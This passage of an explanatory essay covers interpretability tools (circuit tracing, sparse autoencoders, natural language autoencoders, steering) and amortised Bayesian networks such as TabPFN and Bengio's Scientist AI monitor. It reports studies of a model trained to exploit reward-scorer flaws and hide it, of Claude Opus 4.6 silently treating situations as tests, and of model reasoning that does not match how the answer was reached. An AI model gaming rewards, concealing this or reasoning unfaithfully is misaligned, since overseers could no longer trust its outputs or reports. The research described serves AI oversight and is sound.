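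Tracing can also expose written reasoning that is untrue. In one case, the model had to compute a cosine and multiply it by 5, and the user suggested that the final answer was 4. The graph showed the model dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, which it then presented as the cosine. The researchers had guessed what they would find, so the case does not show that they could catch such reasoning without already suspecting it.

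### How much the features leave out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They write that even in those cases, the findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Part of the loss comes from the features themselves. For Haiku, 30 million features reproduced the feedforward outputs with an error of 21.7%. A smaller model with 18 layers was tested on prompts that the original had answered correctly with less than 80% confidence, and the version with features predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of them. Researchers can add the missing amounts back for a given prompt so that the outputs match exactly, but these corrections have no interpretation.

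More is lost when people make the graph small enough to read. Ameisen and colleagues score a graph's completeness by how much of the input to its important parts comes from features it includes. For one prompt about an acronym, the score fell as they removed the less important parts:

| Parts of the graph kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A graph can also be complete and still describe the wrong mechanism. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the original model and in the version with features, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged more and more over the following layers. The method also took the attention patterns as given. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph shows that "Sally" came from earlier in the text, but not that the model attended to it because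 it had followed "Aunt" before. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention patterns too. Researchers at several other organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, have replicated and extended circuit tracing, and Neuronpedia presents their results.

Other groups have found more basic problems with sparse autoencoders. In 2024, OpenAI trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. When the autoencoder's reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4's predictions were only as good as those of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same data from different random starting points, and in one case only about 30% of the features matched. The sparse prior therefore does not fully solve the identifiability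 problem, and a researcher who finds a feature for deception may not find it again after retraining the autoencoder.

Heap and colleagues (2025) fitted sparse autoencoders to transformers with random weights, and the features scored about as well on a standard automatic test of interpretability as those from trained transformers. Readable features therefore don't prove that a model has learned anything. In the same year, Google DeepMind's team reported that a simple classifier trained on raw activations detected harmful requests better than one that used sparse features. By December 2025 the team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards methods that directly solve safety problems, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains.

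### Turning activations into sentences

Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) describes a similar shift by Anthropic's team, from trying to fully understand networks towards work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

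Large language models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so the need for methods for reading their internal states is growing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The natural language autoencoder is one of these translation tools. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the language model they want to study. One learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards both copies for accurate reconstruction. This is again an autoencoder, but its latent variable is a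 paragraph of English instead of a list of strengths.

This training doesn't directly reward true descriptions. If the first copy swapped the words "cat" and "dog" everywhere and the second copy swapped them back, the reconstruction would be just as good. This is the same problem as the dot's rotation. The copies probably keep to ordinary English because they start out as models that already use it. The descriptions therefore have to be checked against other evidence, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did when they audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The descriptions suggested that the model sometimes took a situation to be a test without saying so, and independent methods supported that reading. In another test, AI agents investigated a model deliberately trained to misbehave, and those with the descriptions did better than those using the baseline methods.

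The Jacobian lens is a simpler tool that reads out single concepts from an intermediate layer. It measures how small changes in an activation would affect the output, and averages the effect over many positions in many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by sorting activations into clusters and discarding the clusters that give noisy results. Their version finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, such as Texas in the question about Dallas.

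### Sentences built from templates

Before large language models, researchers tried to make text controllable by designing the latent variables. *Learning Neural Templates for Text Generation* (Wiseman, Shieber and Rush, 2018) presents a model that describes a restaurant from a table of facts. The model generates a sequence of discrete latent states, each of which produces a short run of words, and neural networks compute the probabilities. One state might produce the restaurant's name, the next "is a", the next a price range and the last a type of food.

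A sequence of states is therefore a template. The states have no labels in training, so the model learns by adding up the probability of every way of dividing a sentence among them. After training, the method finds the most probable division of each training sentence and collects the sequences that occur most often. A user can set the form of a sentence by picking one of these sequences, without writing a request in words, and the model fills in the facts. For example, a template that begins with the type of food gives a sentence such as "Indian food is available at the Golden Palace".

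The states were easy to name when the subject was narrow. In the restaurant descriptions, nearly 90% of the words that a typical state produced from the facts table belonged to a single kind of fact, compared with less than half in Wikipedia biographies. Control also reduced quality somewhat. The best version scored 59.8 on the restaurant descriptions on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human-written text, compared with 65.9 for an ordinary neural network and 43.8 for simple fill-in templates.

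### Prompts, fine-tuning and steering

A user can get a current language model to begin a sentence with the type of food by asking it to. Prompting requires no access to the model's internal variables and can control properties that the model's developers didn't anticipate. Developers can also fine-tune a model on examples of the behaviour they want, or steer it by adding a feature's direction to its activations.

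AxBench (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For each of 500 concepts, the methods had to bring the concept into the answers to unrelated instructions. Another language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is their harmonic mean, which is zero if any of the three is zero. Claude 3 Sonnet called itself the Golden Gate Bridge when that feature was set to ten times its maximum, and a model that did this instead of following instructions would score zero.

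| Method | Average score (out of 2) |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.89 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of changes to the activations (LoReFT) | 0.74 |
| Adding one direction trained for the concept (ReFT-r1) | 0.54 |
| Adding the average difference between texts with and without the concept | 0.24 |
| Adding a sparse autoencoder's feature | 0.17 |

Sparse autoencoders also did poorly at recognising concepts. The average difference between activations ranked a text with the concept above one without it about 94% of the time, compared with about 70% for the autoencoders' features.

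The comparison put sparse autoencoders at a disadvantage in one respect, because it chose each feature by its label. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found that many features respond to a concept in the input but do little to produce it in the output. Leaving out features with little effect on the output made steering two to three times as effective, close to methods that train on labelled examples. A note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether it will steer behaviour. Users cannot predict the effect of setting a variable from a name based on what activates it. Wentworth described the same gap between labels and meaning in probabilistic models.

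One weakness of prompting is that another prompt can override it. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), some of whom had worked on AxBench, developed a better way to train steering directions, which substantially narrowed steering's gap with prompting. When used to keep a concept out of answers, steering also withstood attacks that defeated prompt instructions. An operator who has to stop a determined user from getting something may therefore prefer steering, even though prompting works better with cooperative users.

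Features can also help to control behaviour that nobody would think to mention in a prompt. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the systems that score AI answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. For example, those systems supposedly gave higher scores to poems that ended with a verse about the poem itself. A feature for the flaws was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only 1 of 100 cases without the conversation format. Suppressing this feature and related ones cut the probability of starting the extra verse from about 48% to 12%.

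Suppression did not remove everything the model had learned from the training. The same model recommended chocolate for soup, and the graph showed that most of the influence on this answer came from ordinary recipe features, along paths that bypassed the suspicious ones. Suppressing the suspicious features still changed the recommendation to vegetables, but a behaviour with several causes can persist after one is removed.

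### Models with named concepts built in

Some developers combine the two approaches by training a flexible network with a layer of named concepts near its output. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues give each number in this layer a meaning, such as "negative review", and train it to match labelled examples. A weighted sum then turns the layer into scores for the next token. A user can see which concepts raised a token's score and change the text by setting a concept's value by hand.

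A few named concepts cannot encode everything a model needs to write a sentence, such as grammar. The researchers therefore add a second group of unnamed numbers, which feeds into the same weighted sum. If these numbers also encode whether a review is negative, that information bypasses the named concept, and turning the concept down may have little effect. To prevent this, the researchers train a classifier to predict the concept from the unnamed numbers, while training the network to make the classifier fail.

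On reviews from Yelp, setting a concept produced the intended kind of review 95% of the time with this safeguard and 69% without it. On encyclopedia entries in 14 categories, the figures were 76% and 21%. Classifying the reviews by their concepts was as accurate as with an ordinary fine-tuned model, at between 98% and 99%. The generated reviews were less fluent, with a perplexity of about 13 compared with 7. (Perplexity measures how surprising another language model finds the text, so lower is usually better.)

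Guide Labs, a start-up, applied the idea on a much larger scale in Steerling-8B, released in February 2026. The model has 8 billion parameters and divides its internal state into about 33,000 concepts named in advance, about 100,000 discovered during training, and a remainder. People have to name the discovered concepts afterwards, as they do with the features of a sparse autoencoder. The company estimates that Steerling-8B reaches about 90% of the capability of comparable models, with less training data.

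Guide Labs reports that concepts contribute more than 84% of each token's score, but the small remainder can still determine the answer. Suppose the concepts add 10 to the scores of both "Austin" and "Dallas", and the remainder adds 1 to "Austin". The remainder is only an eleventh of the score for "Austin", but it raises that word's probability from 50% to 73%, and the concepts don't explain the choice. A better test is to delete the remainder and measure how well the model still performs. Guide Labs found that this made only a small difference on several standard benchmarks.

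## TabPFN and Scientist AI, networks trained to approximate Bayesian inference

Steerling-8B adds designed structure to a flexible network by building in named concepts. Designers can also put the structure into the training data. They write a generative model, draw artificial datasets from it, and train a flexible network to give the answers that exact Bayesian inference would give for them.

This saves time once the network is in use. An exact posterior usually requires a sum or an integral over every possible explanation of the data, and an inference engine has to start again for each new dataset. Amortised inference pays most of that cost once, during training. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021) introduced prior-data fitted networks, which take in a whole dataset and return an approximate Bayesian prediction. The method works for any prior from which designers can draw samples.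 (A prior here is a distribution over the processes that might have produced a dataset.)

### Learning Bayes' rule from coin tosses

Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, and every bias between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. After seven heads in ten tosses, the probability of another head is (7 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 8/12, or 0.67. Engineers use the same "add one" rule in spam filters.

A network can learn this answer without anyone giving it the rule. The designers draw a random bias, toss a simulated coin eleven times, hide the last toss and ask the network for the probability that it is heads. They do this with 1.1 million coins. Under the uniform prior, every number of heads from 0 to 10 is equally common in the first ten tosses, so about 100,000 of the coins show seven. Their biases differ but are mostly high, and about 66,700 of them land heads on the hidden toss. If the network states a probability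 q for all these coins, its average log loss on them is

−(2/3) log q − (1/3) log(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = 2/3. Stating 0.7, the share of heads observed, would cost an extra 0.0026 nats per coin. Training therefore pushes the output towards 8/12, although the network never sees any coin's bias.

The same argument works for a table D of labelled rows and a new row x. The output with the lowest expected log loss is the posterior predictive distribution, which *TabClustPFN* (2026) writes as

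p(y | x, D) = ∫ π(y | x) p(π | D) dπ

Here π is a process that could have generated the table. The formula averages the predictions of all such processes, weighting each by its posterior probability. The method applies the calibration theorem for discriminative models to data from a generative model, so it requires both a flexible, well-trained network and a prior that fits the world.

If the designers had simulated nearly fair coins, as though each had already landed heads in 50 of 100 earlier tosses, the network would learn to output 57/110, or 0.52. Because the tosses of every simulated coin were independent, the network would also fail, with either prior, to detect that a machine alternates heads and tails. After ten alternating tosses, it would give heads a probability of 50%, although the next result is certain.

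*Universal priors* (2026) tested how close such a network comes to exact Bayesian inference. The experiment used a prior over only a few distributions, so that the exact estimate was easy to compute, and chose distributions on which even that estimate made sizeable errors. The transformer's estimate differed from the exact one by an amount that was very small compared with those errors. Researchers cannot run this check on a prior as large as TabPFN's.

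### A prior over causal models

TabPFN makes predictions for tables, such as a spreadsheet of loans in which one column records whether the borrower repaid. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, describe the version that made it widely known. Their prior consists of structural causal models. In such a model, arrows connect causes to effects, and each variable is a function of its direct causes and some noise:

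zᵢ = fᵢ(direct causes of zᵢ, noise)

Their software generates each artificial table in five steps:

1. It draws the size of the table and a random graph of causes and effects.
2. It gives each arrow a random function, such as a small neural network, a decision tree or a rule that sorts values into categories.
3. For each row, it feeds random numbers into the variables that have no causes and passes the results along the arrows, adding noise on the way.
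4. It picks some variables at random as the table's columns and one as the target. The others stay hidden.
5. It may distort columns, round their values or delete entries at random.

One of these models could describe the clinic, with pneumonia as the target, the shadow as a column and fluid as a hidden variable. Given the clinic's 400 records, TabPFN should predict a pneumonia probability of about 0.7 for a new patient with a shadow. But its output would contain no separate estimate for fluid, because it is a single prediction averaged over all the graphs and hidden variables that might explain the table.

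Hollmann and colleagues trained the network only on artificial tables, about 130 million of them. Training took two weeks on eight consumer graphics cards. A user supplies labelled and unlabelled rows together, and the network predicts the missing labels without changing any of its parameters.

### Accuracy on real tables

The main tests used 29 classification datasets and 28 regression datasets, in which the target is a number. None had more than 10,000 rows or 500 columns. The baselines included random forests, support vector machines, simple neural networks and three methods based on boosted trees, which had dominated this kind of prediction for two decades. The strongest baseline was CatBoost, one of the boosted-tree methods. Scores were scaled so that the best method on each dataset got 1 and the worst got 0, and the table shows each method's average over datasets.

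| | TabPFN | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Classification, default settings | 0.939 | 0.752 |
| Classification, up to 4 hours of tuning | 0.952 | 0.822 |
| Regression, default settings | 0.923 | 0.872 |
| Regression, up to 4 hours of tuning | 0.968 | 0.875 |

This scale magnifies small differences. If the best method on a dataset ranks 91% of pairs correctly and the worst ranks 90%, a method at 90.5% scores 0.5. The speed advantage is easier to interpret. TabPFN took an average of 2.8 seconds per classification dataset and still beat a four-hour run of AutoGluon, a system that tunes and combines many models.

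The classification scores measure ranking and accuracy, not calibration. By default, Hollmann and colleagues apply a temperature of 0.9 to calibrate the output. With two classes, this raises a probability of 80% to 82%. Exact posteriors under a correct prior would not need this correction. But the correction does not prove that the prior is wrong, because TabPFN averages the predictions of several runs, which tends to pull probabilities towards the middle.

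For a numerical target, TabPFN returns a probability distribution, which may have several peaks. In one demonstration, it predicted the pattern of light and dark bands from the landing positions of 1,000 photons that had passed through two slits. CatBoost's predictions were substantially worse, even after tuning for this task.

### Larger successors and independent tests

Many groups now build networks of this kind. *DCD-PFN* (2026) mentions LimiX, which models all the columns jointly, and Mitra, which uses a more carefully mixed prior. Google has released TabFM. Prior Labs, the company that develops TabPFN, describes the latest version in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026). This version has 220 million parameters and accepts up to a million rows and 6,000 columns.

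On TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets, the most accurate variant of TabPFN-3.5 beat the best conventional method in 96% of comparisons and the best rival network in 57%. TabPFN-3.5 also ranked first among 52 methods on ScoringBench, which applies proper scoring rules to the whole predicted distribution. The ScoringBench result is better evidence that its probabilities are good than the rankings in the 2025 paper.

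Networks like TabPFN have had more difficulty with real tables outside their prior. A hospital may want predictions for patients at a new site or for next year's patients, but the rows of an ordinary artificial table all come from the same process. Prior Labs cites a 2026 benchmark, BeyondArena, in which earlier networks of this kind fell behind well-tuned conventional models on such data and on very large tables. The company then changed its prior to include tables whose test rows come from a different group than the training rows. TabPFN-3.5 ranked first on BeyondArena overall, but tuned conventional neural networks still did best on new groups, later periods and large tables. When Prior Labs left out tables with more than 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best methods on new groups and later periods. The company's evaluation of new groups differed slightly from the benchmark's usual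 procedure.

These figures come from a company that sells access to its models. A 2026 comparison by other researchers, *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*, was less favourable. TabPFN also did slightly worse than AutoStan's program in Dürr's test with outliers.

### A readable prior and an unreadable network

Some benefits of explicit structure survive in TabPFN because people can still read and change the prior. For example, the software deletes entries from the artificial tables completely at random, so a gap never contains information about the target. Someone who knows this can predict that TabPFN might fail to use the evidence from silent seismic stations, and can add a column recording which stations were silent. Designers can also correct the prior, as Prior Labs did for new groups. Drift-Resilient TabPFN, another variant that *DCD-PFN*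 mentions, uses causal models that change over time.

Outsiders can read only a description of the prior, though, because Hollmann and colleagues did not release the code that generates the artificial tables.

The network that applies the prior is as hard to interpret as any other. It has no variable for fluid and does not output a most likely graph. Hollmann and colleagues explain its predictions with SHAP, a general method that estimates how much each column contributed to a prediction. On loan data, the explanations showed simpler patterns for TabPFN than for CatBoost. But SHAP can be applied to any classifier, so this benefit doesn't come from the prior.

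TabPFN's inference is also inexact. Changing the order of a table's columns can change the model's predictions, even though the order carries no information. The developers reduce this problem by shuffling the columns several times and averaging the predictions.

Training on causal models does not make TabPFN's predictions causal either. *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) points out that networks like TabPFN learn only to predict, so they are not designed to estimate what a treatment would do. Given the hospital records of pneumonia patients, for example, TabPFN would probably predict the same misleadingly low risk for those with asthma as the earlier model did. *Does TabPFN Understand Causal Structures?* (2025) investigates whether the network has even learned to represent causes internally.

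### Scientist AI

TabPFN averages over hidden explanations without reporting them. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer, wants to build a network that outputs its explanations in ordinary language and gives each one a probability. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed this system, called Scientist AI. It would be designed to explain the world without having goals in it. It could also estimate the probability that another AI system's planned action will cause harm, and block the action if the risk is too high.

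In June 2025 Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the idea. It began with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million, according to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025). Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of the idea so far in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They worry that current training methods, which teach AI systems to imitate people and then to please them, also teach goals that nobody intended.

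Safety is the main reason to want a posterior over many hypotheses instead of one best guess. Suppose two theories explain all the records about a new chemical process equally well. Under one, the process is harmless, and under the other, it has a 20% chance of causing an explosion. A system that picks one theory will estimate the risk at either 0% or 20%, and the data don't determine which. Averaging the two with equal weight gives 10%, and a safety check with a limit of 1% would block the process.

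Most text consists of claims, many of them false, so the Scientist AI design starts by separating claims from facts. For example, the training data would record that the Flat Earth Society said in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. That record is true, but whether the Earth really accelerates upward becomes a latent variable. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements enter the data as facts.

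A network called the Predictor then estimates the probability of any statement, given others. It can answer directly or use a second network, the Explainer, which proposes latent statements that might matter. Suppose an engineer has written that a dam is sound, and someone asks whether the valley below will flood tomorrow. The Explainer would suggest the statement "the dam is sound". If the Predictor gives that statement a probability of 90%, and a flood 2% if it is true and 60% if it is false, then

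P(flood) = 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.078

A user can see that most of the 7.8% comes from the possibility that the engineer is wrong. With many latent statements, the system could not go through every combination, so it would average over a few sampled ones.

### What the training is meant to guarantee

The training loss has to be lowest when the Predictor's probabilities equal the exact posterior. Training must also never reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers, a condition that Bengio and colleagues call consequence invariance. For example, publishing a forecast that a bank will fail can start a run that makes the bank fail. If developers rewarded a system whenever its published forecasts came true, it could learn to make self-fulfilling forecasts. The Predictor would instead learn from a fixed dataset and treat the effect of publishing a forecast as one more thing to predict.

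Sometimes more than one forecast would come true if published. Publishing a 5% risk might leave the bank's risk at 5%, while publishing 90% might raise it to 90%. Ordinary code outside the network would then choose between the forecasts, using criteria that people can audit. It would also withhold any answer the Predictor rates as too dangerous to release.

With enough computation, the Predictor is supposed to approach the exact posterior. It could still be wrong if the data were misleading, but it should rarely be more confident than the data justify. For example, the share of questions on which it gives a probability above 95% when the exact posterior is below 90% should shrink towards zero. The proof is short because Bengio and colleagues assume that the Predictor converges to the posterior on nearly all the questions it will meet.

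They also assume that the system considers at least one correct model of the world, which would avoid misspecification. They support this by pointing out that its models can include computer programs of any length. That makes the assumption more plausible than it is for naive Bayes, but a long program starts with a very small prior probability, and it may take a lot of data to overcome that.

Their main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, one that would make a specified harm too likely even with the safety check in place:

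P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

To define R, they compare randomly initialised Predictors that have the same training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous ones at any level of loss, and C is the most by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance would be at most one in a million. (Both figures are invented. The paper argues that R and C are small but does not estimate them.)

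Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a serious catastrophe would require the Predictor to underestimate many risks in a coordinated way. If a harmful plan had to pass 20 safety checks, and each failed independently 1% of the time, the probability that all 20 failed would be 10⁻⁴⁰. But a single misunderstood concept could make them all fail together, so the actual probability depends on how often networks have errors in common, which nobody has measured for this design.

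### What exists so far

The 2026 paper is theoretical. It lists requirements for separating claims from facts but does not provide a finished algorithm. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes proposed experiments to test the paper's assumptions. In another experiment, which LawZero has run and lists among its research, language models could often identify with perfect accuracy which sentence's internal activations researchers had disturbed. That study tested existing language models and does not show how well a Scientist AI would work.

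Results from other systems support parts of the plan for Scientist AI. Minimising log loss has produced well-calibrated base language models, and TabPFN shows that a network can learn to approximate Bayesian predictions well enough to be useful. But TabPFN's developers could simulate 130 million tables and knew the right answer for every hidden entry. Scientist AI has no equivalent source of training data, because nobody can simulate that many worlds along with everything their inhabitants would write.

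### Objections and replies

Any real Predictor will have limited computing power, so its probabilities will differ from the exact posterior. Bengio and colleagues say users can allow for this with a safety margin. If the error is at most 2 percentage points and an action's risk must stay below 5%, the system should allow the action only when it estimates the risk at less than 3%. They add that limited computing power does not give the Predictor a reason to deceive anyone, which seems right. However, the margin works only if someone knows how large the error can be, and they leave measuring it to future work.

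Another objection is that the hypotheses may not mean what they appear to mean. The network might use "the dam is sound" to represent whether engineers call the dam sound, and the two would differ exactly when the engineers were wrong. Natural language autoencoders have a similar weakness. Bengio and colleagues answer that each statement has to fit many kinds of evidence at once, including measurements, translations, paraphrases and contradictory claims, so a nonstandard meaning would explain the data less well. They present this as a premise to test, for example by checking whether the Predictor gives paraphrases the same probability. It is a good reply for dams, which people can measure, but a weaker one for statements about intentions, which nobody observes directly.

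The network could also encode knowledge that it never puts into words. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully solved this problem. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* summarizes a talk by Bengio and makes the narrower claim that such a system may withhold knowledge but will not lie.

Calibration is hardest to test for rare catastrophes because there are too few of them to count. Suppose the Predictor estimates that a kind of action has a 1 in 100,000 risk of causing an accident, when the true risk is 1 in 1,000. A trial of 1,000 such actions would have a 37% chance of producing no accidents, and no one would want to run it if an accident could kill thousands. The guarantee about overconfidence does not help much, since it limits only the share of all questions on which the Predictor is overconfident and allows large errors on a few unusual ones.

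Scientist AI's design requires predictions about the future to use the same causal mechanisms that explain past data. An estimate of the risk that a new dam will collapse would rely on facts about concrete and water, which engineers can check without waiting for a collapse. This helps with disasters that have familiar causes, but the data may not contain enough information to predict one with an unfamiliar cause. Bengio and colleagues say that their theorems do not establish whether the posterior would reflect the danger in that case.

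A commenter on the forum LessWrong thought that *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* distinguishes too sharply between agents and predictors. A network that rates chess moves is a classifier, but it becomes a chess player if someone plays the moves it rates highest. The 2026 paper accepts that a system built around the Predictor can be an agent even if the Predictor is not. Its theorem therefore covers only the danger that the Predictor develops hidden goals, and not deliberate misuse or the safety of agents that other people build with it.

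Finally, companies that accept none of these restrictions may build powerful AI first. In an April 2026 interview with Bengio for 80,000 Hours, Wiblin summarised the critics' view that the leading systems are improving so quickly, and cost so much to match, that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter. Bengio said that the approach requires changing only the training objective and the way the data are processed. In principle, developers could use the same architectures and computing power as for ordinary language models, although nobody has shown that the result would be as capable. LawZero also proposes using Scientist AI to monitor other companies' systems, which might not require it to match them at everything, though it would still have to understand their plans well enough to recognise a dangerous one.
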